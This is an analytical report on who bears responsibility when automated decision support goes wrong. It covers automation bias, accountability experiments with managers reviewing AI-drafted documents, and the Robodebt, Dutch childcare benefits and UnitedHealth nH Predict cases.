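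The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is an exception to this pattern. The press blamed the computer, and the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless patients reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on them and had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of well-publicised accidents. She studied press coverage and official reports, largely American, so her cases show how blame is assigned in public but not how often employers discipline staff unfairly.

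Experiments give some support to the idea that people look for a human to blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI system even when both performed the same action. They also saw the developer, though distant, as a major cause, which reduced how much causality they attributed to the user. A clerk might therefore be blamed less in a scandal if the public knows that a vendor built the model.

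But blame can also move away from people. Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which implies that decision-makers can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. The two findings are compatible if the manager who chose to delegate avoids blame and the clerk who signed receives it.

### Can responsibility exceed the scope for decision?

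Most people would find it unfair to blame the clerk for the model. Adensamer and colleagues put the principle in one line: "Responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making." As an argument about blame, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she could have changed it, and if she knew or should have known enough to do so.
2. What an employee can change depends on her authority. What she can know depends on her training, her time and her access to information.
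3. With decision support, other people settle part of the outcome when they choose the data, the model and the threshold. The employee can neither change these choices nor scrutinise them.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame her for that part of the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* states a widely accepted principle that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. It is much easier to dispute the claim that the employee could have known or done little. Thompson does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance, so he would not excuse a clerk who deliberately avoided learning what the model uses.

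He is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. They usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The clerk with 40 files did not choose her queue, but instead of examining 12 files and signing the other 28 unread, she could have missed her target or told the team leader in writing that it was unrealistic. If she said nothing for two years, she may deserve some blame, though less than if speaking up had been easy.

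Managers pose a bigger difficulty for the principle that responsibility can never exceed control. The team leader has to answer for decisions he never saw, made by clerks he may not have hired. Under the principle, this would be unfair, and so would much of ordinary management. The principle also appears to contradict the rule that a manager who delegates a task stays accountable for it.

Managers control more than the objection assumes, which partly answers it. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake, if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. The team leader did not choose which of the 28 unread files would be handled wrongly, but if he set the length of the queue, he could have predicted that some would be.

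This doesn't cover every case. If he trained the clerk well and gave her a reasonable queue, and she still made a bizarre mistake, he would not be to blame, yet the head of department could properly expect him to explain what happened and see that someone put it right. Cooper and colleagues distinguish being accountable from being to blame, which requires that a person caused harm through some fault. An organisation or a law may make people accountable who were not directly responsible for the harm, because of their position, their ability to explain what happened or their ability to pay.

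The principle is therefore sound as a limit on blame, but the duty to answer can extend further, so blame and the duty to answer must have different consequences. If the team leader loses his job over an error he could not have prevented, he is being blamed for it, not just asked to answer for it. The town, however, can reasonably compensate an applicant even if no individual was at fault.

A person can explain a decision she did not control, but she can't correct a record she has no access to. She can only pass the problem on to someone who has that access, so the people responsible for repair must include someone with the authority to carry it out.

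Separating blame from answering could also let people off too lightly. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for choosing not to judge individuals. Richard Falkenrath, a former White House aide, called its assignment of responsibility "imprecise, anodyne and impersonal". Thompson argues that an account which leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers. Even if an inquiry in the town hall punishes nobody, it should establish who approved the threshold and what that person knew at the time.

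### Who took responsibility in one large organisation

Employees often work out among themselves who takes responsibility for a system. Thuis, Li and van Heck (2023), in *Who Takes Responsibility for AI?*, studied this in a large organisation where AI had shifted people's tasks and some of them did not understand parts of the work they were expected to take responsibility for. They found three patterns, in which responsibility was shared, centred on the data scientists, or centred on the business domain experts, who know the field in which the organisation uses the system.

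Thuis and colleagues attribute all three patterns to how shifts in AI-related tasks interacted with the explanations people needed and the steps they took to provide or obtain them. The heating allowance illustrates how this might work. If clerks help choose the model's inputs and analysts review doubtful scores with them, each group understands part of the result and they may well share responsibility. If analysts set the threshold and the clerks cannot follow their explanations, the clerks may come to see the scores as the analysts' responsibility. But if the analysts hand over a finished model with explanations that experienced clerks can judge, responsibility may move to the clerks.

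Whether each of these patterns works well depends on the setting. Responsibility centred on domain experts would suit clerks who can get a faulty model suspended, but it could make clerks who can only override single cases a moral crumple zone, blamed for faults they had little power to prevent. The study covered only one organisation, so we cannot tell from it which pattern is most common.

Unclear roles can make the lack of knowledge worse. Narayanan and Vendraminelli (2024) found that AI developers made better use of domain experts' knowledge when it was clear whose job a task was. If the town's analysts don't know which clerk to ask about prepayment meters, they may build the misunderstanding into the model.

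A division of responsibility that works at first may not last. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *PhD Defence* (2026) summarises Thuis's doctoral thesis, which draws on more than three years of research within a large organisation. She found that responsibility for AI shifted as people, algorithms, tools and processes changed. The town might decide who deals with faulty scores when it launches the system, then have to decide again when the vendor refits the model or the only analyst who understood it takes another job.

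## Do people check less carefully when a system has prepared the decision?

Even a clerk with the training, time and authority to correct a system's recommendation may approve it without checking it, while remaining formally responsible for catching errors.

### Complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Complacency* means that a person stops actively monitoring a system because she assumes it is reliable. If the clerk has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong, she may stop opening the files.

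*Automation bias* means giving a system's output so much weight that one ignores other information. For example, a clerk accepts the system's score even though the payslip in the open file shows a lower income than the one the system used. Psychologists divide the errors this bias can cause into errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it.

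People can also rely on a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the person. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites experiments showing both over-reliance and under-reliance, and notes that how a recommendation is presented also affects how people use it. A clerk who had to apologise to a pensioner for a bad score might start overriding scores by default, so frequent overrides do not prove that she is checking carefully.

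A researcher writing for Tech Policy Press found that systems that gave direct answers, instead of supporting people's own deliberation, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

### Why it is hard to watch a reliable system

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Organisations automate a decision because a computer can consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, but they then ask a person to check the computer. The checker cannot repeat its calculations and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. The clerk can recalculate one household's income, but not a score based on ten thousand past applications.

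Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade if people don't use them, so someone who has only monitored for years may be out of practice when she has to step in.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey reported that complacency about automated systems is worst when people have other work to attend to, and that it disappears when the system is visibly unreliable. Experts were as susceptible as novices, and extended practice did not eliminate it.

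A more accurate system can therefore lead people to check its work less effectively, although it may still be worth having. Suppose the town's software gets ten applications in every hundred wrong and an alert clerk catches seven of them, leaving three errors. A better version gets only two wrong, but the clerk now trusts it and catches neither. Applicants are better off overall, but her review no longer protects anyone. If the town still holds her responsible for those two errors, it is relying on a kind of attention that people are bad at sustaining.

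One way around this is to leave part of the decision entirely to people. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries regardless of fault, was handling about two million claims a year and accepting around 96 percent of them. In 2018 it planned a system that could accept simple claims but not decline any, with staff deciding the rest. A similar heating allowance system would approve the obvious cases and leave every possible refusal to the clerk. Those approvals would be fully automated, so the town would need to make someone responsible for looking for wrongful ones.

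Another method is to plant errors to keep reviewers alert. This looks promising, but it works by making the system less reliable, and researchers have tested it too little to say how well it would work in an office.

### A flight simulator with a faulty aid

*Automation*, an early report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both the drawbacks and the benefits of relying on an aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, press a button when they passed certain points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond and what to do, while the rest had only their instruments.

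The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
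| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, although the instruments in front of them contradicted every one.

People using the aid still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At the same rates, the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong about a fifth of the time, though people would probably have watched a worse aid more closely.

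On average, the students believed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Too much trust therefore does not fully explain their errors. They may have followed the prompts because the joystick task took up most of their attention. A clerk with 40 files to process might follow a system's recommendations for a similar reason.

Asking employees how far they trust a system may reveal little about how closely they check it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how much of a task people hand to AI, what checks they make afterwards and whether they take back control. In its exploratory results, trust ratings only partly captured the patterns of oversight in these records. People also delegated more when graphs accompanied the AI's output. A vendor who adds a chart to every score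 might therefore make clerks check less, even if the chart is meant to help them check.

### When skipping the check is rational

People may check too little even when they are not biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model of a rational worker who decides whether to delegate to AI and verify its output. Some workers in the model check less than their institution wants because their private costs differ from the institution's. Tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can also lead to very different behaviour.

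The heating allowance can illustrate both results. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and examining a file takes the clerk 28 minutes longer than signing it. If an undetected error later costs her 400 minutes of complaints and rework, and she would catch a share *v* of the errors by examining the files, then examining a file saves her time only if

0.1 × *v* × 400 > 28, or *v* > 0.7

A clerk who would catch 72 percent of errors should examine every file she has time for, while a colleague who would catch 68 percent should sign them all without reading them. Suppose the same error costs the household and the town the equivalent of 1,000 minutes. For them, checking is worthwhile if the clerk would catch more than 28 percent of errors. Any clerk who would catch between 28 and 70 percent will therefore skip checks that the town would want her to make.

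The town could narrow this difference by training her to find more errors, by making checks quicker, or by making her answer for the errors she misses. If her share of the loss from a missed error rose to 600 minutes, she would check if she could catch more than 47 percent of errors. But the larger share would not give her more time, and she could still examine only 12 of the 40 files.

### Does being held accountable make people check?

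In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants whom they made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for probably matters. A clerk who answers to her team leader only for the length of her queue has little reason to open a file.

Parasuraman and Manzey warned that this evidence was not conclusive, and a study of professional pilots conflicts with it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This made no significant difference to how they performed. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable checked more.

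This second result is only a correlation, and the researchers looked for it after the main comparison had found no difference. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can add little. Formal accountability may work better on people who don't yet feel responsible for the result, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

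### Can people shift the blame to a machine?

The consequences of an error for the person who made the decision depend partly on how others judge her. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) suggests that delegating to a machine shifts blame more easily than delegating to a person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl describe the benefit as avoiding punishment. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), they wrote that decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt. The later wording is more cautious, since a person can escape punishment and still be guilty.

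The result may not apply to someone who takes advice and then decides for herself. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), people saw selfish decision-makers who had followed AI advice as more responsible than those who had followed human advice. Punishment depended on what the decision-maker did and what the advice recommended, but not on whether the advice came from AI or a human.

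The clerk's position is closer to that of the people in the second experiment, so the machine might not protect her from blame. But the experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, and neither shows whether people check less when they expect to escape blame.

### Calling the software an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on what happens when an organisation describes AI as a member of staff, measuring both checking and perceived accountability. In a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, 31 percent said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their company listed AI agents (software that takes on tasks or roles) on a chart of the organisation or its work.

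About a week later, the managers could take part in the experiment. Of the 857 who did, 813 passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. Wiles and colleagues randomly told them one of three things about who had written the drafts:

- The manager had used an AI tool.
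- An AI employee called ALEX-3, who reported to the manager, had written them.
- A human employee called Alex, who also reported to the manager, had written them.

The documents were identical in all three groups.

The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) with recall (the share of all the errors that she flagged):

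F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, her precision is 0.7, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 score is about 0.47. This is close to the average in the experiment. Most of these experienced managers missed more than half of the errors, regardless of who had supposedly written the documents.

Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did have effects among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

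| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with "AI employee" | AI agents on chart: AI tool | AI agents on chart: change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
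| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

These detailed estimates come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. They released a new version in July, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the July version also puts 23 percent of managers in the subgroup and reports a fall of about 16 percent in error detection.

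Wiles told HRD that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet see it as their own, but that if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it. She also thinks managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. In the paper, she and her colleagues describe an "accountability wedge", in which managers see the AI as partly accountable although only people and organisations can face consequences.

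The increase in requests for further review is harder to interpret. The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. Managers in this subgroup caught only 37 percent on average even with the tool label, so asking was often the right choice. On the March draft's measure of whether managers asked when they should, the subgroup did better under the employee label. Wiles described the increase to HRD as managers "kicking it down the road", but some of them may have recognised that they had checked badly.

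Whether a second review helps depends on how carefully the second reviewer checks. Parasuraman and Manzey reported that people who share monitoring work may each make less effort, as they sometimes do in other group tasks. If the clerk signs quickly because her team leader will look at the file, and he signs quickly because she has already looked, the file gets very little checking despite the two signatures.

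### How strong is the subgroup result?

Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but they did not randomly assign managers to organisations. Managers whose companies listed AI agents differed from the others in several ways. For example, 31 percent of them worked in companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 percent of the others, and fewer were executives. The experiment can therefore show that the label affected these managers, but not that listing AI agents on the chart made them susceptible to it.

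The subgroup is also small. If it made up the same 23 percent of the 813 participants, it contained about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. The label's effect on F1 scores differs by an estimated 0.084 between these managers and the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be large or almost nothing. The corresponding differences for accountability are significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. The evidence on requests for review is statistically stronger.

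A researcher who compares enough subgroups will also find some effects by chance. In 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, an average of one will look significant at the 5 percent level. Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at this subgroup, since the phrase "AI employee" should mean more to people whose company uses it. They also checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could produce the same pattern, and concluded that none could. They report in their draft that they registered the outcomes in advance, but not whether they also registered this subgroup. A new experiment that recruited enough of these managers from the start would be much more convincing.

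The finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Some may have checked ALEX-3 less because they assumed it had already proved itself, rather than because it was called an employee. The managers also assigned accountability after finishing the review, so it is unclear whether they checked less because they felt less accountable or accepted less responsibility for the result because they had checked it poorly.

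Press accounts have made the findings sound more general than they are. According to Fortune (2026), co-author Matthew Kropp believes that employees working with humanlike AI tools became lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. HRD wrote that only the human employee's work received careful scrutiny, but in the full sample managers were just as accurate with the human's documents as with the tool's. Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, a summary for MIT, that the overall differences were insignificant and the 16 percent fall occurred only in the subgroup.

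BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors, but it mentions only "more than 1,200 managers", not the subgroup. The two percentages probably reflect different measures. The F1 score, which also depends on false alarms, fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or 16 percent. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37 percent, or about 19 percent, which is closer to BCG's figure. Both are relative changes, which sound larger than a fall of seven percentage points.

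Hsu, Bedard and Kropp work for the research institute of BCG, a consultancy, and Wiles is at Boston University. BCG's summary recommends that firms redesign their workflows to combine AI output with human judgement, which is the sort of work consultancies sell. This commercial interest is another reason to want a replication by researchers with no stake in the advice, though it does not make the results wrong.

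Wiles advises giving every AI agent a human owner who will answer for its mistakes. The experiment did not test whether naming an owner makes anyone check more carefully. The pilot study suggests that it may not, unless the owner also comes to feel responsible for the work.

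## What happened in organisations where unclear responsibility led to harm?

Three real cases had much higher stakes than the experiments on checking, in which nobody lost money or medical care when a participant missed an error. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Dutch officials wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents. In the United States, patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long they will need care. All three systems ran for years, unlike Austria's profiling of job seekers, which the AMS never made compulsory.

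Four questions help to compare the cases: how people's tasks changed, who had which information, who could stop or correct the system, and who answered for the harm afterwards.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. To find people it had overpaid, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax office records, which typically covered a whole year. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the scheme averaged the yearly total and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

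Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefit. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$500 each. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system would conclude that it had overpaid her by

0.5 × (500 − 100) × 13 = A$2,600

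She would owe none of it. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer treated a mismatch with the tax records as a lead and could ask an employer for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt moved this work to the recipients, who had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. If they could not, the department kept the averaged figure. From 2016 the system could raise a debt without any employee examining the file. A Senate committee reported in 2017 that the number of these interventions had risen from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

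Robodebt was no longer decision support once the department had removed the human checks, so complacent reviewers cannot explain the errors. The department left recipients to do the reviewing, without access to its records or any authority over the result.

DHS designed and ran the scheme, but a second department, Social Services (DSS), was responsible for social security policy and legislation. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, DHS set out the essential features in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle, and told DSS about them in October. DSS sought legal advice on its own and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission later found no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS at the time. In January 2015 DHS told its own minister in a brief that the law might have to change, but the proposal that ministers took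 to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

The division of work gave each department a reason not to check further. DSS could assume that DHS had dropped the unlawful part of the design, and DHS could assume that DSS would object to anything unlawful. Neither had to confirm that the system DHS built was the one the lawyers had considered.

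The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Mark Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Withnell was general manager of business integrity at DHS, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. The unclear division of responsibility probably made the deception easier, because DSS depended on DHS for its knowledge of the design. If one named official had been required to check the final design against the legal advice, Withnell would have had to deceive someone who was looking for this problem.

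Several people could correct individual debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme stayed in place, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a more senior body. The department could therefore lose a case, cancel that debt and keep calculating others the same way.

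Outside scrutiny also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled that investigation. In 2018 the head of DHS raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel. The scheme continued until November 2019, three years after it first drew heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The government then announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that one recipient's debt, calculated this way, was unlawful.

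The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Between 2016 and 2019 the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, and the scheme was linked to several suicides, according to *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* (Kyabram Free Press). The government promised refunds in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

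Holding individuals to account took much longer. In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred five officials and Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, to the new anti-corruption commission. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It had to reconsider after its inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had ties to one of the six and had not adequately withdrawn from the decisions. The investigation began in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission published findings of serious corrupt conduct against Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four of corruption. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

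Morrison's case illustrates what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry, a finding he rejected. The anti-corruption commission considered the narrower question of whether he was corrupt and decided that he was not. According to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'*, the anti-corruption commission attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison welcomed this and argued that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can be honest and still not ask enough questions. But if a minister may rely on his department, and that department can rely on another, a legal problem can easily fail to reach anyone who has to resolve it.

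### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance, and the benefits department of the tax administration could reclaim it if it later found them ineligible. From 2013 the department used a risk classification model to score how likely each application was to involve errors or fraud. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand.

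The model therefore determined which files an employee would examine, but the employee formally decided the outcome. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International objected that reviewers received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. A reviewer did not know, for example, whether the score was due to an implausible number of childcare hours or the parents' nationality.

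A reviewer who knows the reason for a score can check that reason. If it is the number of childcare hours, she can call the provider, confirm the figure and close the file. Without a reason, she cannot show that the suspicion was unfounded and has to search the whole file for something wrong. Childcare benefit involved contracts, invoices and parental contributions, so a determined reviewer had a good chance of finding a missing signature or an unpaid amount.

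The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

Individual reviewers would have found the discrimination hard to see. Suppose that 10 percent of applications contain a paperwork error, regardless of nationality, and that the model sends 20 percent of non-Dutch applicants but only 5 percent of Dutch ones for review. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, careful reviewers would find 20 errors by non-Dutch applicants (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1) and 5 by Dutch ones. Reviewers who judged every file fairly would still catch four times as many non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones, and they might take the difference as evidence that the model worked. Amnesty warned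 of a similar feedback loop, because the model learned from earlier results.

The department read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of her childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros. It also refused payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. A sympathetic reviewer had little power to reduce the debt. The country's highest administrative court supported the strict reading until October 2019, which made it even harder for anyone in the department to argue for a milder one.

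Much of the harm started outside the model. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a particular childminding agency and stopped payments to families who used it. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017). They had come under suspicion as a group, and the team did not need scores for their individual applications.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the department, wrote in a memo that the department had acted wrongly towards these families and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Palmen knew enough to identify the problem and her job was to give legal advice, but only her superiors had the authority to pay compensation.

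In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised officials, ministers, parliament itself and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month, shortly before an election that was already due. The prime minister's party won, and he returned to office. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), again found failures in every branch of the state. The state has accepted that it must repair the harm, and victims can each receive at least 30,000 euros in compensation, but few individuals have faced lasting consequences.

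The Dutch case is only partly a responsibility gap. The all-or-nothing policy had identifiable supporters with plenty of authority. Responsibility for the model was much less clear. Reviewers had to deal with the families it selected but could not find out why it had selected them, and nobody effectively protected applicants from discrimination in the selection.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

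Medicare Advantage is a privately run alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. When a patient leaves hospital but still needs nursing or rehabilitation, the insurer decides how long to pay for that care. In 2020 UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth, which manages such care with a model called nH Predict.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They report that NaviHealth's model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need to stay and suggests a discharge date.

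A NaviHealth case manager enters the information, runs the model and assembles the medical records. She can press for a longer stay or recommend that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's physicians makes the final decision. On paper, the model only supports the case manager's recommendation and the physician's decision.

According to the former employees, the prediction changed from a guide into a target after UnitedHealth took over. Ross and Herman obtained documents in which NaviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. The company calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so under the 2023 target, ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay 101. Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal.

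UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told STAT that its medical directors base refusals on Medicare's criteria, and denied that it encourages employees to use the tool to refuse care. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. But Amber Lynch, a case manager whom NaviHealth dismissed in 2023, said her supervisors held her personally to the target. She also said she had missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

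It makes a large difference whether the target applied to the company or to each employee. Suppose the model is right on average, and patients predicted to stay 17 days do so with a standard deviation of 8 days, because some recover faster than others. If a case manager has 50 patients leaving in a month, chance alone makes their average stay vary with a standard error of

8 / √50 ≈ 1.13 days

One percent of 17 days is 0.17 days, so the case manager would miss the target in about 44 percent of months, even if the model were unbiased and she made no mistakes. A company with 10,000 patients would have a standard error of 0.08 days and would miss the target only about 2 percent of the time. One percent could be a sensible forecast for the whole company, but a single case manager can meet it reliably only by influencing when her patients leave.

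The people involved also had different information about the patient. Case managers spoke to patients and nursing homes, while the model's predictions drew on a set of entries and the records of similar people. An average will be too short for many patients who are sicker than the comparison group, and a patient's condition can worsen after the prediction. In 2021 employees complained internally that physician reviewers had cut off patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read all the documents.

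One case manager had 27 patients on her list, and 40 in a busy week, and told the reporters that she could not possibly handle them all properly. As with the town hall's two signatures, a physician's approval did not guarantee that anyone had independently assessed the patient's need.

Patients could appeal, but they often had to pay for care while they waited. In 2020 the model predicted that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. A judge then found that the insurer had given no good reason for its refusal and should pay for her care in full. The ruling did not settle how UnitedHealth used the model.

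Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. She was close to being a moral crumple zone, because she dealt directly with patients and, by her account, lost her job partly over a number that depended on other people's decisions.

### What the court has decided about UnitedHealth

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide coverage, knew it was inaccurate, and required employees to follow it under threat of dismissal.

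In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in February, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the other two, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, to continue. At this stage a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

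One of these allegations, which UnitedHealth denies, is that more than 90 percent of the refusals are reversed on appeal. Even if the figure is correct, it does not mean that 90 percent of all refusals are wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few who got near the end of the process so that no case reached a court. For this reason, the judge let the plaintiffs sue without completing all four levels of appeal.

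The contract claims depend on UnitedHealth's promise, in its insurance documents, that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court may therefore have to distinguish formal from real authority. UnitedHealth can point to a physician who made each final decision, so the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that the software had effectively made it already.

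In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. It ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care, along with documents from its internal AI Review Board and the names of the board's members. It did not require the company to produce the model's source code or data, because it considered them irrelevant to the contract claims. How UnitedHealth managed its employees may therefore matter more to the outcome than how the model calculates. UnitedHealth also told the court that thousands of employees had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, so the problem of many hands will make it hard to work out who did what.

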